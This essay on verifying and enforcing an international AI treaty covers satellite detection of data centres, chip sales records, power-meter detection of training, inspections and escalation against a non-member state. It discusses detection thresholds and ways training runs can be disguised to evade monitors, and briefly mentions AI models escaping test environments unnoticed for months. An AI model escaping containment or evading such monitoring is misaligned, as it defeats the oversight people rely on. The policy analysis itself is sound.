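A government that resents the monitoring can leave things out of its reports, so other members will want to check them. Some checks need no cooperation from Ruritania. Foreign satellites can photograph the data centre, and the company that sold the chips knows how many it delivered. Other checks need increasing cooperation: honest reports by the state, measuring devices on its equipment, and inspectors inside the building. States have used all of these methods to monitor nuclear weapons for decades, and they have missed important things with each one.

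### Recording nuclear tests from abroad

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty's organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations anyway. Many record ground vibrations, while others detect sound from explosions in the ocean and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

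North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network recorded all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was probably less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but more than 20 seismic stations still detected it. Analysts can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other.

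Proving that an explosion was nuclear takes longer, because it depends on radioactive gas leaking out of the rock. A station in northern Canada picked up traces of xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and detecting it after the 2013 test took 55 days. The recordings also reveal little about the bomb. When North Korea announced in January 2016 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, experts doubted it because the explosion was so small, but they could not rule out every version of the claim. The treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected test, but only once the treaty is in force.

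All states that have signed the treaty can get this network's data, so Costa Rica does not have to take Washington's word that a test has happened. An AI authority could give its small members the same independence by buying its own satellite images and sharing them with all members. But instruments on other continents cannot detect a training run, so outsiders have to look for the building, the electricity and the chips.

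### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency has its widest access in states that accept full safeguards. These states declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, samples, cameras and seals. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Inspectors are good at detecting false declarations about places they can visit. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

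Full safeguards have been much worse at finding places that a state never declared. Until 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had told them about. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline it. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards.

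India's safeguards cover only the sites it has listed. Under a plan announced in 2006, it listed 14 of its 22 power reactors. Inspectors can establish that nobody diverts fuel from those 14, but they learn nothing about the other eight or about India's weapons plants.

The United States lets the agency choose sites to inspect from a list of civilian facilities, but it may exclude anything with "direct national security significance" and decides for itself what that covers. The agency has inspected only a few of the listed sites and learns almost nothing about the American arsenal, which the arrangement was never meant to reveal. The United States offered these inspections in the 1960s largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. An AI power that opened a few data centres for the same reason would make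 monitoring fairer but would reveal little more about its most dangerous projects.

North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in April 2009. Since then the agency has relied mostly on satellite images, which its analysts check for steam, cooling water discharge and other signs that the Yongbyon reactor is running. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist, a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but the images could not show what was inside. Similarly, a data centre looks the same from orbit whether its computers are training a frontier model or streaming films.

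A government can accept inspections without joining the treaty behind them. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because it makes most of the world's AI chips.

### The draft agreement's limits on training and chips

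How easily outsiders can find an AI project depends on its size, and the size that matters depends on the treaty's thresholds. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set very low ones in their draft agreement of November 2025:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
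- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the first rule. The rule on chips affects few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense when combined with the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. The time a run takes is then:

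time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about five years. The draft gives 7.3 days and two years because it assumes 50% utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Either way, somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the level the draft prohibits.

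The table applies the same formula to larger clusters and adds a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. The last column combines judgements from Scher and colleagues and from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

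| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | Very low |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month | High |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Very high |

Outsiders can probably find a site large enough for a developer to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, but a site that reaches 10²² FLOP in that time can be far too small for them to find. The draft's thresholds are therefore enforceable only if governments search their own territory thoroughly. Under the draft, governments would spend two years on this search, starting with clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and working down to the smallest.

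An opted-out state would probably not accept such a search, and it could not accept the draft's procedure for approving training. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must submit all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The draft's enforcement measures go as far as military action. A threshold would determine only what Ruritania has to report. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP fits what outsiders can check, although it would have to fall as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

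### Observation from outside

Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission. Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images to look for the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations that distinguish large AI data centres from warehouses. Its analysts count the fans on the cooling units, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and from this calculate how much power the computers draw and roughly how many chips there are.

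Epoch AI's public database, compiled in this way, lists 99 data centres. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s. At its launch the database covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% (range 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more than a private group can. Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so its coverage understates what the method could find.

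Estimates for individual sites are fairly rough. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power consumption to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an implausible amount for the building, because analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Images can still be used to correct official accounts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares company announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and finds inconsistencies at both.

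Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s, but warn that this limit rests on a single analysis. One open-source program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Aircraft could take sharper pictures of smaller sites but need permission to enter a country's airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the power company's help. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

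Arms control treaties offer an unintrusive way to protect this kind of observation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, their own tools for observing from outside, such as satellites. They also promised not to deliberately conceal anything to impede this observation. Scher and colleagues put both promises in their draft. Ruritania could make them without letting any foreigners into the country. If it were then found to have hidden a site, that would be evidence of a violation, whatever the site was for.

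Outsiders can also test any model that the Ruritanian company sells abroad or publishes. A foreign safety institute could buy access and ask the model for help with a pathogen. Such a test reveals much more about the danger than an overhead image of the building, but it is possible only after release. The company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and may never give customers the version without safeguards.

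### Records held abroad

A member state can learn a lot about Ruritania by asking its own exporters, because few companies make AI chips. Many steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with six to 59 for most dual-use nuclear goods under export control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. One Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced processors.

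Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for several very large clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A sales record shows who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is now.

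Many chips belong to a few large cloud companies, which rent them out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that providers already record each customer's chip type, hours, power use and network traffic for business purposes. If the Ruritanian company rents chips abroad, its provider could warn the authority about a large training run without looking at the company's code or data.

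One proposal would have providers count chip-hours and send a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of the threshold. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours on H100s, so a warning at half the threshold would come after 3.5 million. Each provider sees only its own customers, so the authority would have to combine the records. In the same study, software classified workloads as AI training or something else with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but did worse when a run used several providers.

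Even a data centre in Ruritania may have records abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, stresses that building a centre locally does not guarantee a country's control if a foreign company runs it. The operator's home government could ask for usage figures. If Ruritania forbade the operator to hand them over, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's.

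Supplier records are least useful for monitoring the countries where the suppliers are based. If the United States opted out, the state being monitored would control the sales records of Nvidia and the five cloud companies. Taiwan's production records would still provide an outside check if Taiwan was willing to offend the United States, its main protector. China has its own chipmakers, so foreign records cover a shrinking part of its supply. For these two countries, which matter most, outsiders would depend more on satellites and on what each government chose to report.

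### Reports and whistleblowers

Only a model's developer knows some facts about it, such as how it did on safety tests or whether it has ever broken out of a test environment. Ruritania would have to collect these facts from its developers and pass them on. Domestic laws can make that fairly easy. A California law of 2025, for example, gives developers of large frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

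A reporting deadline helps only if somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took months to notice some of the escapes it disclosed in July 2026. The treaty should therefore require developers to log what their models do during tests and review the logs regularly. The time limit for telling the authority should run from when the company first learns of an incident, rather than from when the government finishes its own assessment, as under the International Health Regulations.

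Self-reporting alone is a weak basis for trust. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on its members' reports. The Soviet Union joined it but built an enormous biological weapons programme, which, as Wasil and colleagues note, remained hidden until defectors exposed it.

Many people work on an AI project, from researchers to the technicians who install the cooling, and any of them could also reveal violations. The draft agreement would forbid members to punish anyone who reports a violation in good faith, void any contract that forbids such reports, and require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers very useful for checking on other countries at almost every size of cluster, including sizes that satellites cannot detect.

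Ruritania might regard such a system as an invitation to spy. It would find it easier to promise only that it won't punish people for telling the authority about dangers in the mandatory domains, which would leave it free to prosecute anyone who sold trade secrets. Other states can offer asylum whether or not Ruritania agrees. A single informant may be mistaken or malicious, so the authority should treat a tip as a reason to look at satellite images or ask questions, rather than as proof.

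Secret research is even harder to detect than secret training, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, some aimed at covert projects. Since an opted-out state would not have to limit its research, the authority could skip most of these methods and wait until the research produced a model that had to be reported.

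### Devices on the equipment

A power meter can help distinguish training from other uses of a data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. A data centre that runs finished models for many users lacks this regular cycle, because requests arrive at random.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a facility's main supply could detect the repeating cycle in power use that AI training produces. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the study tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96%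 of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms per site per day. Longer observation largely solves this. Over a full day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers tried. An authority watching 100 sites under those conditions would get a false alarm about once every ten days. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

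These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulated data centre. The method also detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off. An alarm would be a reason to ask Ruritania what the site was doing.

Some evidence from real hardware suggests that signals from a chip's power cables can reveal what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth,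 which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. Nobody yet knows how well this works on other chips or in a hall with thousands of them.

The chip's own software also reports its power use, but the operator controls that software and could forge the readings. An outside probe avoids this problem, but it needs physical access to the hardware and, in the researchers' view, probably continuous on-site monitoring.

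A fast probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings per second, and they cite other research in which physical measurements of chips exposed a model's design, its weights, or the text users had typed. A slow meter on the main supply is much less likely to reveal these secrets, and the authority could attach it without touching the computers. Ruritania has good reason to insist on the slow meter, even if it is less accurate.

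*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to check a data centre without reading its secrets. A device on the line between the data centre and the outside world converts all traffic into timestamped hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, but it is practically impossible to recover the data from it. The monitor holds only the hashes unless a dispute arises. The operator then has to show that the work it declared would have produced traffic with the same hashes. According to the paper, the method cannot help to find an undeclared data centre.

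None of these devices can show a model's capabilities. A meter would register training runs for a weather model and a hacking model in much the same way, so the authority would still need the results of safety tests.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can count chips, check meters for tampering, and examine the locks and procedures that protect a model's weights, but only at sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling declared sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

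The difficulty of inspection also depends on the number of sites. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centres of all kinds at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Inspecting only the data centres above 10 megawatts would therefore be a task of similar scale, though their number has surely grown since 2023. Inspecting every site above 0.1 megawatts would take a far larger organization.

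Under the draft agreement, a party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. A government may hesitate to accuse another publicly when it could be wrong, or when the other might demand an inspection in return.

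Inspectors can sometimes monitor a site without entering it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived for years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the factories. A meter on the power line at the edge of a data centre would work on the same principle, and a defence ministry that would never admit inspectors might accept one.

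The host can also stop inspections at any time. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. According to Wasil and colleagues, both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but compliance became harder to confirm without inspections. Each country could still count the other's silos by satellite but could no longer check how many warheads were on a missile.

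### A minimum package for an opted-out state

Other states could reasonably accept, at a minimum, a short set of reports from Ruritania that they can partly check from outside, plus limited access to its largest data centres. The table shows one possible version of this arrangement. Ruritania would continue to report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, so they need no separate system.

| Subject | What Ruritania reports | What others observe | What inspectors never see |
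|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The place, owner and capacity of each site above 1,000 H100-equivalents | Satellite images and chip sales | Customers' files and messages |
| Training runs | Each run above 10²⁵ FLOP, before it starts | Cloud records and slow power meters at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Training code and data |
| Dangerous abilities | Safety test results, before release or publication | The behaviour of released models | Model weights |
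| Incidents | Escapes, thefts of weights and serious misuse, within 24 hours of discovery | Accounts from victims and whistleblowers | Unrelated police and intelligence files |
| Biological design tools | Any tool that could help somebody make or improve a pathogen, whatever its size | Published research and publicly available tools | Unrelated drug research |
| Military models | The size of large runs, the security standard for the weights, and any escape | Satellite images and, if the ministry agrees, meters outside the fence | Targets, missions and performance |

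A company that stayed just below the reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s could still complete a reportable run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would need about ten months. The draft agreement's rules provide a much larger margin of five years. In exchange for the smaller margin, Ruritania's universities and small companies could mostly ignore the system. The higher threshold is for meters, which are necessary only at the largest sites, where a developer could finish such a run within a month.

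The package leaves out the training code and data that the draft agreement requires. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to decide whether a training run may go ahead, so the inspectors need to know what the run will do. The authority could not forbid a run in an opted-out state, so it would have much less use for the code and little reason to risk leaking it.

The authority needs test results it can trust. Ruritania's own safety institute could run the authority's tests on the company's computers while one or two foreign observers watched. The observers would see the questions and the scores, but the model's weights would never leave the building. Detailed answers to questions about pathogens should stay there too, since a full record of them would be dangerous. The company could still present a weaker version of its model, but the authority could compare the scores with the model's behaviour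 after release.

Ruritania would also have to admit technicians a few times a year to maintain the meters. Without these visits, nobody could be sure that a meter was measuring the whole site. An unscheduled inspection of a civilian data centre would require evidence from at least two independent sources, such as a satellite image and a whistleblower, and members could block it by a three-quarters vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ruritania could cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion, as states may during chemical weapons inspections.

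This package would probably expose a large secret training run at a large site, because the developer would have to evade several independent checks at once. It would be much less effective at detecting small systems. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a biological design tool that a drug company trained on a modest cluster and did not report, and meters cannot detect misuse of an existing model. For these dangers, the authority would depend on Ruritania's honesty, whistleblowers, and defences such as DNA screening.

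If Ruritania left the treaty, the reports and the access would stop, but the authority would still have satellite images, foreign sales records and tests of released models. It would know that there was a very large data centre outside the capital and roughly how many chips it held, but not what the chips were being used for.

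## From a warning to action against an opted-out state

As long as Ruritania remains a member, the authority can question it, send inspectors and suspend some of its membership benefits, as well as monitor it from outside. Answering a mistaken question might take Ruritania a few days, but a mistaken penalty could damage its economy, so each step should require stronger evidence than the one before. No treaty or draft sets out such a procedure for an opted-out state. The table shows one possible procedure, based partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

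| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | What Ruritania may contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The authority's technical staff | One unexplained sign | How much detail it has to give |
| Challenge inspection | The staff, unless three-quarters of the members' council object | Two independent sources | Whether the sources are independent, and what inspectors may see |
| Finding of a breach | A panel of judges and engineers from uninvolved states | Clear and convincing evidence | The facts, with one appeal |
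| Suspension of chip sales | Automatic, unless two-thirds of members object | A finding of a breach | Whether the penalty is proportionate, and whether the breach has ended |

At no step may the authority order Ruritania to shut down a data centre or a model.

### An undeclared building

In March an analyst at the authority notices a new building in satellite images of a disused Ruritanian aluminium smelter. It covers only 2,000 square metres but has a row of tall cooling towers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a building of that size can hold about 10,000 H100s, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Ruritania has not declared a data centre at the smelter, so the authority asks what the building is.

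The draft agreement gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge such a question and five days to answer it, as Scher and colleagues explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. Ruritania replies on the fourth day that a private company is mining cryptocurrency there, which it does not have to report. This is plausible because a smelter already has the heavy power lines that a mine needs, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

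### Why one signal is not enough

Suppose that 40 states have opted out and one of them is violating the treaty. A detection method flags 90% of violators but also wrongly flags 5% of the other states. On average it flags 0.9 guilty states and 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged state is guilty is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.95) ≈ 32%

The method is fairly accurate, yet a flagged state is probably innocent, simply because there are so many more innocent states than guilty ones. Now suppose the authority runs a second, independent check of the same quality and acts only if both checks flag the state. The expected number of guilty states falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the number of innocent ones falls to 39 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.1:

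0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.0975) ≈ 89%

The disadvantage is that a violator now escapes 19% of the time instead of 10%.

The improvement to 89% depends on the second check being independent, meaning that innocent states flagged by the first check are no more likely than other innocent states to be flagged by the second. Real checks rarely meet this condition. A cryptocurrency mine gives off a lot of heat and uses power steadily day and night, so an infrared camera and the electricity company's records would both flag it for much the same reason as the satellite images did. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the innocent states that the first had flagged, the probability of guilt after two alarms would be only 45%. Other methods can raise false alarms for different reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some ways of looking for hidden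 sites may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

Human sources can also be less independent than they look. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. Most of the detail came from one of them, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Before the speech, American military intelligence had warned that another of the four was a fabricator.

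For the smelter, the most useful second source would detect something a cryptocurrency mine lacks. Chip sales records would help because mines mostly use chips that are useless for AI. In April a member's customs service reports that 12,000 AI chips went to a trading company with an office at the smelter. Ruritania may argue that the chips went elsewhere, but it cannot use the mine to explain both the building and the shipment.

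A government may be willing to share such a report with the authority but not with Ruritania, for fear of exposing an informant. A few experts with security clearance could then trace the report to its origin and give Ruritania a summary to respond to. This is not entirely fair to Ruritania, but if the authority accepted only evidence it could publish, it would lose many of its best leads.

### Opening the gate

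*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that satellite images are especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and inspectors may then spend up to 84 hours at the site. The same paper suggests comparing a data centre with its building plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

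The inspectors find the 12,000 chips at the smelter. The operator's logs show an unreported training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that took about seven weeks.

If Ruritania had kept the inspectors out, that would also have been a breach, and an easy one to prove. The panel could have punished the refusal without deciding what was in the building. But it should not have treated the refusal as proof of secret training, because governments also turn inspectors away to hide corruption, protect unrelated military secrets or avoid looking weak.

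### Iraq and the burden of proof

Iraq obstructed UN inspectors throughout the 1990s, but they still destroyed a large part of its chemical weapons and missiles. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign as a precedent for using force against a state that resists inspections. The campaign also ended the inspections for almost four years. A few weeks after the bombing, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection commission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and the complaint now looked at least partly true.

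Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, including several dozen that intelligence agencies had suggested. They found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. In 2004 an American-led investigation concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

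The disastrous findings in this case came from governments, not the UN's inspectors. But the Security Council's rules made such a mistake easier by requiring Iraq to account for every weapon it had once had. Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Some governments then treated the weapons that were unaccounted for as hidden.

Ruritania could get into similar trouble over chips. If its records covered only 11,000 of the 12,000, the other 1,000 might be in a secret cluster, or the company might have thrown them away after they failed. The treaty should require companies to record the chips they scrap, and a gap in those records should lead to more questions rather than a finding of guilt. Any government accused on the basis of secret intelligence can now point to Iraq, which is another reason to have a panel make the findings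 rather than the accusing state.

At the smelter, the panel can find with some confidence that Ruritania failed to declare a data centre and a training run. It does not yet know whether the model is dangerous, and researchers disagree about who should have to prove that. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger and proposes tests that would settle whether a model is dangerous, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

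For an opted-out state, it seems best to divide the burden of proof. Ruritania should have to produce the test results, since nobody else can. If it does, anyone who wants to act against the model itself should have to show that it is dangerous.

### Losing chips and customers

A suspension of chip sales is a fairly mild penalty, especially if it covers only Ruritania's large data centres and ends when the missing reports arrive. If the panel is wrong, sales can resume. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, points out that AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that cannot replace them gradually loses computing power. But this pressure takes years to build, and it would do nothing about the model the smelter has already trained.

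Members could also stop buying AI services from the company responsible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Hoffman and others, who found that treaties tend to work better if they deal with trade or finance and include a means of enforcement. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because governments that sign trade treaties usually want to sell more, whereas the government behind a secret training run may care mainly about power.

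The conditional AI safety treaty, which the same paper proposes, would intervene more directly, because its network of AI safety institutes could have a dangerous project paused. Each state would enforce the pause itself, so Ruritania's own police or regulators would deal with the company. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* adds that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states and the potential for conflict. The design would work well if the company had deceived Ruritania's government, but badly if the government had built the site itself, because the violator would then be in charge of enforcement.

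### The end of the North Korea panel

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and from 2009 a panel of experts investigated how the country evaded them. The panel was investigating reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia when its annual renewal came up for a vote in March 2024. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April.

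The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, and the United States could have vetoed any vote to end them. The panel's mandate did expire, so a single veto of its renewal was enough to end it. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement team later that year. It publishes similar investigations but lacks the UN's standing, and Russia calls it illegitimate. Governments no longer receive a common account of the facts and can choose which account to believe.

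An AI treaty should therefore give its monitors a permanent mandate. Penalties could also take effect by default, as they did under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to that deal complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China dispute that they are valid.

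The automatic suspension in the table follows the same principle, but it would still fail if the country that makes the chips went on selling them. Penalties can also take effect and still not work. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

### How the draft agreement treats outsiders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much harsher, because they regard a superintelligence built by any country as comparable in danger to a nuclear war. It would ban frontier training everywhere, including in countries that never joined. A country outside the agreement would face several restrictions:

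- Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorization to sell it other advanced chips.
- Nobody in a member state could fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research there. MIRI says that researchers who moved abroad to continue such work should know that they risk arrest.
- It could not demand a hearing under the dispute procedure, which is open only to members.

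The duty to admit inspectors within 24 hours would not bind outsiders, since they have not agreed to it. The draft instead encourages members to spy on outsiders.

A member with "credible evidence" that any state was developing superintelligence, or was about to, could take what the draft calls protective actions. Except in an emergency, it would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review the action, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand.

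The draft lowers the standard of "credible evidence" by specifying that any unauthorized training above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A member would therefore need evidence only of a large training run, and the smelter's run was 20 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The satellite images and the customs report might have been enough to justify sabotage under the draft before any inspector arrived.

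A member could withdraw from the draft agreement with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and no such wind-down. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might fall behind before they could respond.

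The two periods serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves, while Finke wants to let a member leave in time to protect itself. Finke also warns that a government with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it.

A state outside the draft agreement avoids the inspections but is still subject to the ban on frontier training. It also gives up its right to object, so in some respects it is worse off than a member. Scher and colleagues do not claim to offer an opt-out from the ban, and they could not offer one given their view of the danger.

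The chip embargo would affect the matters that Ruritania wanted to exclude, even though an outsider would in principle keep full control of them. The draft has no rules about AI in courts or schools, but a country that could not buy AI chips would struggle to run its own software for hospitals or classrooms, and the restrictions on other advanced chips could affect its phones and cars. This is a strong reason to limit any penalty against an opted-out state to its largest data centres. Otherwise, the authority could use the penalty to control the matters that the state had excluded.

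### War and inaction

The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat could justify acting before an attack occurs. Most international lawyers would probably reject that argument if it were used against a training run. An agreement between other states also cannot take away Ruritania's protection under the Charter.

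Force would also be hard to time. A strike is most useful while the model is still in training, when outsiders know least about what it can do. After training, the company can copy the weights to another country, and destroying the building where the model was trained then achieves little. Strikes can also end monitoring. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

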